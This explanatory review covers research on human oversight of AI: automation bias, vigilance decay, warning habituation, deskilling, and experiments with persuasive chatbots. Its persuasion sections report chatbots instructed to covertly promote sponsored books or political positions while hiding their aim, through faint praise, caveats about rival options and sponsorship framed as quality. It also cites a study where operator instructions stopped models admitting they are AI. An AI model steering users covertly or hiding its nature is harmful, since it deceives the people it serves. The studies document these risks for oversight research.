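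Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in about 7% of cases, measured as errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI. The results of both experiments count against the idea that specialists follow whatever an AI suggests, though neither system was a chatbot or gave arguments for its output.

One likely reason is that a pathologist can see the tissue on the slide, so a prediction that doesn't match it looks wrong. Nobody can tell a false quotation in a legal brief from a true one without opening the case. Reasoning can also make an error visible. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists given GPT-4's advice, errors included, were more accurate when it came as a step-by-step argument than when it came as a single diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. This may be because a specialist can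 spot a bad step more easily than a bad conclusion.

Explanations don't always work this way. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. An explanation is useful if it contains something the reader can compare with what they know. It may do harm, as the cited sources seem to have done, if it only makes the advice look better supported.

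Whether professionals catch an AI's errors also depends on when they see its output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to test their own thinking, while laypeople tended to adopt it as their own. But physicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming a view. Similarly, in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but they were more susceptible to its errors when its output came early. They also sometimes rejected correct advice.

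Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that a professional will catch its errors. The physicians who kept only 35% of their right answers when given wrong but apparently well-sourced advice had already shown that they could answer without help. The order may also make little difference to overall accuracy when most of the advice is good. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Thinking first should help mainly in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

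The evidence about time is the weakest. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more common, but there were too few instances to rule out an increase. Time pressure did seem to make the errors worse by pulling people's judgments closer to the AI's wrong answer. The lawyers in *Lacey* were in a hurry, but the lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours on his draft and still missed three false quotations. Time helps only if people use it to open the sources, and none of this work shows whether they would keep doing so after months of mostly correct answers.

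The pharmacist meets some of these conditions, since he can catch the bad advice about magnesium from memory and has no filing deadline. But he is asking because he hasn't worked out the answer, so he will see the chatbot's view before forming his own. Before reading the reply, he could take a few seconds to recall what he would tell a customer who asked the same question.

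## Can users tell when a chatbot is steering them, and does a warning help?

The pharmacist might avoid following the bad advice about magnesium if he recalls what he would tell a customer, but that won't help him notice steering. To notice it, he has to ask why the reply mentions a particular brand at all. In 2026, one research team measured how often shoppers notice a chatbot's favouritism, and another tested which warnings make people harder to persuade.

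### A book assistant with favourites

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books people saw to be "sponsored", so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

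The search page listed sponsored books first. One version of the chatbot did the same and described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. The "hard sell" version had to push it strongly without revealing the sponsorship. The labelled version pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. The subtle version had to persuade people without letting them notice.

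| | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Hard sell | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Hard sell with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

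Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so most of the effect came from the instructions to persuade. People who used the persuasive chatbot were about as confident as everyone else that their book suited them. They may have been right, since the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent years and sponsoring books at random doesn't make them worse. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but not that it can talk readers into a bad book. The investors who followed a chatbot's advice to choose the more expensive fund are better evidence of harm.

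### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought were favoured from a list of everything they had seen. Their accuracy is the share of those picks that were sponsored. The overall score counts everyone who said no as zero, so the hard sell's 17.9% is roughly 22.3% multiplied by 80.1%.

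Most people did not notice that the chatbot was pushing certain books. The few who did could usually name those books, which suggests that anyone who looked for signs of steering could have found them.

The question may miss some people who noticed the steering and count others who didn't. Someone who saw a "Sponsored" label might answer no because the promotion was disclosed and "bias" suggests something underhand. If so, the 39.9% understates how many people understood what was going on. Salvi and colleagues suggest instead that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot described the books. Being asked about bias can also prompt suspicions that people didn't have while choosing. More than a tenth of those who used the search page reported bias, and their picks were barely better than guesses.

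The study provides little evidence about expertise. About two-thirds of participants read at least two books a month, and three-quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, so neither habit was rare among the people who missed the steering. The researchers do not report whether heavier readers or more frequent AI users noticed more, and they leave AI literacy to future work. They also asked participants not to look the books up online, which ruled out the check a careful reader would be most likely to make.

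### Steering by faint praise

The hard-sell chatbots rarely gave provably false praise, which was only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The gap was 43 points for claims about a book's reputation that sounded plausible but had no support in the catalogue. The chatbots also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

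The chatbots' descriptions of the other books seem to have mattered more. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them perfunctorily. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics and might have pushed harder with readers who already seemed interested. But it suggests why steering is hard to notice. A reader wary of sales talk looks for excessive praise, and a remark that another novel is "well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow" sounds like honest criticism.

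People can also feel in control when someone else has selected their options. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. The writers accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw.

The subtle chatbots used fewer caveats and had instructions to keep their descriptions similar in length. They persuaded fewer people than the hard sell, but still about twice as many as chance would produce, and the share who noticed bias was not clearly higher than on the search page. A company that cares about its reputation might accept persuading fewer people if fewer of them noticed the bias.

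The pharmacist is in a worse position than these readers. They saw several books together and could have noticed that one got better treatment, but his reply mentions only one brand. One remedy is to ask for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for one defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. A table leaves less room for faint praise, and someone who always asks for one doesn't have to suspect steering first. However, the study tested what models write, not whether shoppers would think to ask, and a company could instruct its chatbot to leave the cheaper bottle out of the table.

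### What the "Sponsored" label changed

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 4, so the warning and labels could have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

There are other reasons not to conclude that the label doesn't work. The researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so they didn't randomly assign people to them. The results also differed across the five models. With GPT-5.2, the share of people choosing sponsored books rose from 47.6% to 60.0% when the labels appeared, while across the other four models it fell by an average of about 10 points. Each of these figures is based on only about 80 people, so the difference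 may be due to chance. It could also mean that GPT-5.2 promoted the books less strongly when it was instructed to hide the sponsorship.

The chatbots had to disclose sponsorship whenever they mentioned a sponsored book, but they occasionally weakened the disclosure by presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality, which a printed label beside a search result can't do.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. From this, Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction in the people they steered. That conclusion seems too generous, because more than 60% of people in every group preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most people don't seem to have felt strongly about their choice.

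The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered them the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups and by an insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. In the hard-sell group, about one in six of those who had kept their book (26 of roughly 152) now took the money. Others might have preferred a different book, but the researchers didn't offer a swap.

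The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels and so already knew which books were sponsored. They must have learned something else from the debriefing, probably that the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested giving a disclosure of this kind before the conversation instead of after it. Each of 1,500 British adults rated a government policy, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its aim secret.

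One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same badge plus a statement that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and the start of its actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (on a 100-point scale) |
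|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had essentially no effect. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they didn't need it, because 98% or 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

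Labels on other kinds of material have had similarly little effect. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked Spanish speakers to judge statements about gender. Telling them that AI had generated some of the statements did not change how much they agreed or how quickly they answered.

Persuasion knowledge may explain this. People defend themselves once they recognise a tactic, but they can't learn from "this is an AI" that anyone is using one. A disclosure should help when it reveals a motive that the user didn't already know. The third group's answers fit this, as its members reported being more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and arguing back more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. But they answered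 the questions about awareness and arguing after giving their final opinions, so their answers can't prove that awareness caused the resistance.

The disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, which is a large effect for a warning, but people who saw it still moved 6 points towards a position they had been told the chatbot was instructed to promote. About a fifth of them couldn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

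As in the flossing experiment, people can resist persuasion without judging the arguments well. If the chatbot had a good case for a policy, the warning presumably made people resist that too. Participants warned that a chatbot would try to change their opinions may also have been reluctant to admit that it succeeded, so some of the reduction could be in what they reported rather than what they thought.

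### Why did one disclosure work and not the others?

The other disclosures don't fit this explanation well. "Sponsored" also reveals a motive, as did telling investors that their bank would profit from their choice, yet neither made a clear difference. The table compares what people learned in each case.

| | Bank's interest | "Sponsored" label and warning | Chatbot's aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
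| What people learned | The bank's bonus depended on their choice | The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | The position the chatbot would argue for, its methods and its orders to hide its aim |
| What they didn't learn | Which fund paid the bonus | How the chatbot would favour those books | Which organisation was behind the campaign |
| What was at stake | A few pence | A free e-book | Only their opinion |
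| Effect | None detected | 5.7 points fewer chose a sponsored book, not significant | Average shift roughly halved |

The bank's disclosure is the easiest to explain, because it didn't identify which fund to doubt. If investors had distrusted everything the chatbot told them, they would have rejected good advice along with bad.

The "Sponsored" label pointed to the exact book, so vagueness can't explain why it failed. It may have failed because it identified the product but not the chatbot's behaviour. A reader who saw the label could discount the praise for the sponsored book and still believe the caveats about the other four, and those caveats were among the tactics most closely linked to people's choices. By contrast, people who read the political chatbot's instructions knew that everything it told them served one purpose.

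They also had a better reason to resist, because most people presumably don't want a stranger's software to change their politics. But a sponsored book can be exactly what someone wants, so a reader might notice the label, understand it and sensibly choose the book anyway. The political chatbot also had no information about which disclosure people had seen, so it couldn't explain the warning away as some of the book chatbots did. A company could instruct its own chatbot to do that.

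The motive was also not a complete surprise in the political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to every group as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and even the unlabelled group scored about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness of persuasion. The third group learned more detail about a motive that many of them already partly suspected. The evidence therefore fits better with the idea that a label helps when it tells people which claims to doubt and why they should care than with the simpler idea that it helps when it reveals an unknown motive.

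The difference between the two results may also be smaller than it looks. Without the label, the hard sell raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 41 points above chance. The label removed about 14% of that effect, but given the margin of error, it could have removed as much as 37%. The political disclosure removed about half of the chatbot's influence, but could have removed as little as 35%. These percentages are only loosely comparable because choosing a book is different from moving a slider, but they don't rule out effects of similar size.

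The stakes were low in all three experiments, so they don't explain much. To distinguish between the remaining explanations, researchers could show book buyers the chatbot's instructions before they choose, and compare the effect with that of a plain "Sponsored" label. Some of the sponsored books should be a poor match for what the buyer asked for, so that buyers have a reason to resist the chatbot's steering.

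### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to disclose certain uses of AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that an amending law postponed only some of these duties. They fall on "providers", who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, and on "deployers", who use a system in their work. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets them out:

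- Providers must make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biological traits such as their faces.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

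Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The duties have exceptions, for instance for some police uses.

A nutrition writer who commissions a chatbot and offers it under her own name could herself count as a provider. If it spoke in a clone of her voice, it might also need a deepfake label. A text chatbot that copies her style wouldn't need the label, because the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video. The rule on public-interest text probably doesn't cover a private reply about magnesium either, since it applies to published text.

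None of these duties requires anyone to disclose what a chatbot is meant to achieve, who pays for its recommendations or what instructions it has. For systems that read emotions, the European Commission states that deployers need not explain the purpose. Yet the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list "manipulation at scale" among the risks that the rules should reduce. The main tool for chatbots is a notice that they are AI, and such a notice made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

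The notice is still useful where people might mistake a chatbot for a person. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The rate varied widely between models, role-play reduced it, and hostile instructions from whoever set up the system could stop disclosure completely. A chatbot that speaks as a named person is playing a role, so a reader who asks whether she is really talking to the writer might not get a true answer. Article 50 would at least require the provider to tell her that she is talking to an AI.

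Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising as a better model than the AI label. It requires political adverts to be labelled as adverts and to name their sponsors, though it doesn't govern chatbots.

### Who writes the disclosure, and in whose name?

Researchers had no reason to soften the political chatbot's instructions, so the people who read them saw the real ones. A company does have a reason, because participants who saw the full disclosure thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A company writing its own notice could say that its assistant is "designed to help you make healthier choices", which might be true but would leave out the brand that pays for a mention. People who had read such a notice might be less careful than if they had read nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures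 to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them.

Neither team's experiments used a trusted creator's name; the book assistant was anonymous, and the campaign had no name or reputation. A familiar name might make a disclosure more effective, if readers felt let down by someone they liked. It could also make the disclosure less effective, much as the flossing question raised little suspicion under the American Dental Association's name. Someone who has followed the nutrition writer for years might read "this assistant promotes certain brands" as her endorsement of those brands, even if another company had sold the placement and she had never tried the magnesium.

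## Does vigilance fade with repeated use, and what slows the loss?

An hour-long experiment shows how people check a tool that is new to them, but the pharmacist might use the nutrition writer's chatbot for months, and most of its answers will be right. Vigilance decay is a fall in scrutiny, or in the share of errors caught, over time or with repeated use. It could happen to him in at least four ways. His attention might lapse during a long session. A run of correct answers might convince him that checking is a waste of time. He might see a warning so often that he stops reading it. Or he might rely on the chatbot so much that he forgets the pharmacology he needs to catch its mistakes.

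These are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a break restores attention but not forgotten knowledge of pharmacology.

### Attention during a long session

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment inspired by radar operators who missed signals late in their watch. For two hours, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarizes later research showing that people detect fewer signals as they become rarer and the watch gets longer.

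Someone who reviews a good AI system's work has to watch for a long time for problems that rarely appear. The closest test of this involved Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software and used to ask users by default for permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

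That is a steep fall, but about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early, so fading attention can't explain most of the failure. The fall may also have other causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. They had also seen dozens of similar, presumably harmless requests, so complacency and familiarity could have contributed as much as tiredness.

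The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### A run of correct answers

Complacency can affect someone who is wide awake. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites research that attributes complacency to people giving automated sources a smaller share of their attention.

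Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. One had checked the system's work at first, then decided, "I can offload this." Several realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking. One said that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

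The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic tests. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Because the experiment compared types of error rather than weeks of use, it can't show how quickly complacency sets in. It does suggest that complacency could last because hidden errors don't interrupt it.

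The bad advice about magnesium is a hidden error. If the pharmacist follows it, his infection may take longer to clear, but he would probably blame the infection rather than the advice.

People may become complacent even when a chatbot's answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted their reliance to the adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Misplaced trust was most likely when people also lacked a confident understanding of the topic. The pharmacist's expertise therefore gives him some protection when he asks about drugs, but not when he asks about his health insurance.

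### Warnings people have seen before

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, even if they never decide to ignore it. Psychologists call this habituation. A field experiment published in 2018 measured it with 102 American students, who installed and ranked three phone apps a day for three weeks. Each app came with a list of permissions, and the researchers told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four, such as permission to charge their credit card or delete their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before they began.

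| Share of risky apps rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students saw only about five warnings a day, so their decline in vigilance wasn't fatigue from a long session. They knew what to reject, and at the end they still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7. Yet those with the unchanging warning installed nearly half of the risky apps.

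Habituation probably accounts for a good part of the difference between the groups. Students may also have learned that the warnings were false alarms, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But nothing bad happened to the group with changing warnings either, and their caution held up much better.

Repeated exposure to other messages can also weaken a warning. In three experiments described in *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The paper explains that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or require a different response, reduced the effect.

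Many chatbots print the same line about possible mistakes in the same small type beneath every reply. These experiments didn't test such lines, but this repetition seems very likely to make people stop reading them. People would probably also stop reading a disclosure about paid brands if the writer's chatbot repeated it with every answer.

### Skills that fade, and skills that never form

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged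 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The margin of error for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

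Other things could have changed in those months. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and that the patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas than women, so the detection rate should have gone up. That makes the result more convincing, but the average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

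Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years, and I find it more plausible that the doctors' habits changed. Zhou cites research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was marking it. If doctors had got used to waiting for a mark, they might recover quickly once they knew none was coming. The problem would then be closer to complacency than to lost skill. Not every study finds a loss. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats research by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI over time.

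Patients may still be better off overall. Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. But people need their unaided skill to catch the AI's mistakes, so a decline in that skill can matter even while the combined results improve.

Beginners have a different problem, which is failing to acquire a skill more than losing one. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes research in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who never used it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. The pharmacist learned about magnesium before he had a chatbot to ask, but his trainee may not.

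### Fifteen days with a recipe assistant

Repeated use might also make people easier to steer. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) invited people in the Netherlands to get a recipe from a virtual assistant every weekday for three weeks. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a drink from Belvoir, a real but little-known lemonade brand. The analysis covers 242 people.

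| Average rating (1 to 7) | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the lemonade brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Likelihood of considering the brand | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

People came to like the brand a little more, although their average trust in the assistant hardly changed. Trust may still have contributed, because when people trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10, they tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. The same link didn't appear between days 5 and 10, and trust didn't predict any later change in whether people would consider buying the lemonade.

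The number of conversations made no detectable difference to trust, but the experiment could hardly have found one because nearly all participants completed nearly all of the daily chats. They earned a bonus for completing at least 80%.

The experiment also had no group that used the assistant without seeing the recommendations, so people may have come to like Belvoir just because they had seen its name three times. The researchers asked about two brands the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a comparison, but they analysed only the answers about Belvoir.

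Ischen and colleagues didn't measure scrutiny, and the lemonade may have been good, so the study doesn't show that anyone became less vigilant. The assistant also had no link to the brand or to any creator. Still, the flat trust scores suggest that a company that surveyed its users every week and saw no change in trust could easily miss a change in what they had come to prefer.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

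Claude Code lets people choose how closely to supervise it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing Anthropic's data from early 2026, that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

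Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust building gradually, but adds that manual approval was the default setting. Some people may have disliked that setting from the start and taken a while to change it.

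An agent that runs unsupervised gives its user more to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions doesn't by itself show that experienced users are more vigilant. Without knowing how many harmful actions they missed, nobody can tell whether they caught a larger or smaller share. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

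In Anthropic's later figures, users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that people save their attention for bigger decisions. A developer may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the rejection rate doesn't measure errors caught. The figures do show that the same people who readily approve commands will push back when a question seems worth answering. However, a dangerous command can appear in a request that seems too minor to examine.

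### What users say about their own checking

Long experience can also make people more suspicious. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. Of these students, 35 used language models. Nearly all had come across invented material, and 25 described losing trust. The researchers sum up the students' approach as "assume the output is wrong until checked", and 31 students said they checked answers somewhere other than a language model.

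Yet 28 of the 36 also described overreliance as a risk, so at least 23 people reported both. One doctoral student had asked ChatGPT for statistical code so often that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. The student also accepted code containing a function that fabricated the results they hoped for, and found out only when a graph did not change after they put in new data. They then went back to written documentation and used the model as a last resort. This student became vigilant again only because the failure had become visible.

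A smaller study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), followed eight users for two weeks and compared their first ratings of chatbot conversations with ratings made about 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in 8. Relying on ChatGPT, one user had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them replied that it no longer existed.

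The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. The ratings came from only eight people, and trust was the only one of five measures to reach statistical significance, barely (p = .045). Being asked to reflect also made at least one participant more critical, so people who aren't in a study may never have these second thoughts. In the daily check-ins, people continued to agree with the chatbots and act on their advice, which is evidence against a general fall in trust.

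Survey figures on how often people check AI output are hard to reconcile. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The paper also cites a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

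The samples differ, and Ryser and colleagues may have attracted careful people by recruiting through their university and LinkedIn. But some of their respondents said they always verified the output, then admitted that they relied on its summaries uncritically. They weren't necessarily lying, since "always" may feel accurate to someone who checks whatever seems important.

Records of what people do are less flattering than what they say in interviews. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. The people who relied on it most pasted in whole paragraphs, didn't try to understand the task first, and accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. If interviewed, they might well have remembered that hesitation as a check.

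Interviews are good evidence of why people check, and they show that some users become warier. But they can't measure how well the checking works, because people can't report errors they missed.

### Less checking can still mean fewer missed errors

A fall in checking isn't always bad. Suppose someone reads 200 AI outputs a week. At first 10% are wrong and he catches 80% of the errors, so he misses four a week. Later a better model is wrong only 1% of the time and he catches 40% of the errors, so he misses about one a week.

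| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs a week | 20 | 2 |
| Share of errors he catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors he catches | 16 | 0.8 |
| Errors he misses | 4 | 1.2 |

His catch rate has halved, but he misses fewer errors. Even if he stopped checking, he would miss only two a week, half as many as when he was careful.

Checking less may also be the right decision. For the expert in the earlier calculation, checking an answer was worthwhile only when the error rate was above about 1.6%. On those figures, he should check every answer if the error rate is 10%, but only the answers he has a particular reason to doubt if it is 1%.

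He is now half as likely to catch each remaining error, which matters if those errors are serious. The model could also get worse. If its error rate went back to 10% and he still caught only 40% of errors, he would miss 12 a week, three times as many as at the start. The provider of a creator's chatbot could raise the error rate this way by switching to a cheaper model.

A lower catch rate doesn't prove that he is checking less. Suppose 15 of the original 20 errors were obvious and 5 were subtle, and that he always catches obvious errors but only one in five subtle ones. He would then catch 16 of the 20, or 80%. If the better model makes one obvious error and three subtle ones every two weeks, he will catch an average of 1.6 of the four, or 40%. His catch rate halves even though he is just as vigilant, because a larger share of the errors are subtle.

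### How to tell harmful decay from a sensible saving

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and measure:

- how often the tool is wrong, and what a missed error costs
- how many errors of a fixed difficulty people catch, which means planting some
- how many correct outputs people reject
- what people do to check, taken from logs and not from memory.

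*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several of these measures, including planted errors, how often users overrule the AI, and how long they spend on each review. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, users may be paying less attention. But shorter reviews alone could also mean that users have become faster at the job.

Researchers need to count rejected correct answers because people can catch fewer errors for two different reasons. In signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, they may have become worse at telling good answers from bad (lower sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before objecting (a stricter criterion). Suppose a user at first catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, and later catches only 40% of the errors. If his wrong rejections have fallen to about 3%, then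 on the theory's usual assumptions he can tell good answers from bad as well as before but wants more evidence before objecting, which may be sensible if errors are now rare. If he still rejects 20% of correct answers, he has become worse at telling good answers from bad.

Dropouts can distort a study's results. Of the 402 people who signed up for the recipe experiment, 246 completed all the questionnaires, and 32 of the 134 students in the app experiment took no part after the first week. Ischen and colleagues found that the people they excluded had given average ratings similar to those of the people they kept, which is somewhat reassuring, but they couldn't compare answers that people never gave.

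The people who stop using chatbots may be the most vigilant. In the interviews by Viana and colleagues, 22 of the 36 students had stopped using language models for particular tasks because of the trouble they caused. If half of 100 users catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 40%, the average is 60%. If 30 of the more careful users then quit, the average among those who remain falls to about 51%, although no individual has become less vigilant.

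Model changes also complicate the research, because a year-long study may cover several models. Researchers could freeze the model, but then they would be studying a tool that nobody else uses any more. A better solution is to recruit some new users at each stage and give new and experienced users the same model and the same planted errors. If the experienced users catch fewer errors, the model can't be the reason, though careful users dropping out still could be. None of the studies of chatbots and coding agents described here used this full design.

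### What keeps people checking

Planted errors can be a remedy as well as a measurement, provided users later learn what they missed. The best evidence for this is indirect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people were able to adjust to a bad adviser because they received feedback about the right answers. Planted errors would let a company give that feedback without knowing where the real errors are. They would also make errors less rare, which should help users stay attentive. If someone who meets two real errors a week also met four planted ones, he would have three times as many chances to find an error.

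Planting errors has drawbacks. Users waste time on false problems, and they may learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones. The correction must also reach the user before he acts, so planting bad advice about antibiotics would be fine in a training exercise for pharmacists but reckless in a public chatbot. It also takes a while to estimate one person's catch rate. If he catches 8 of 20 planted errors over five weeks, his true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

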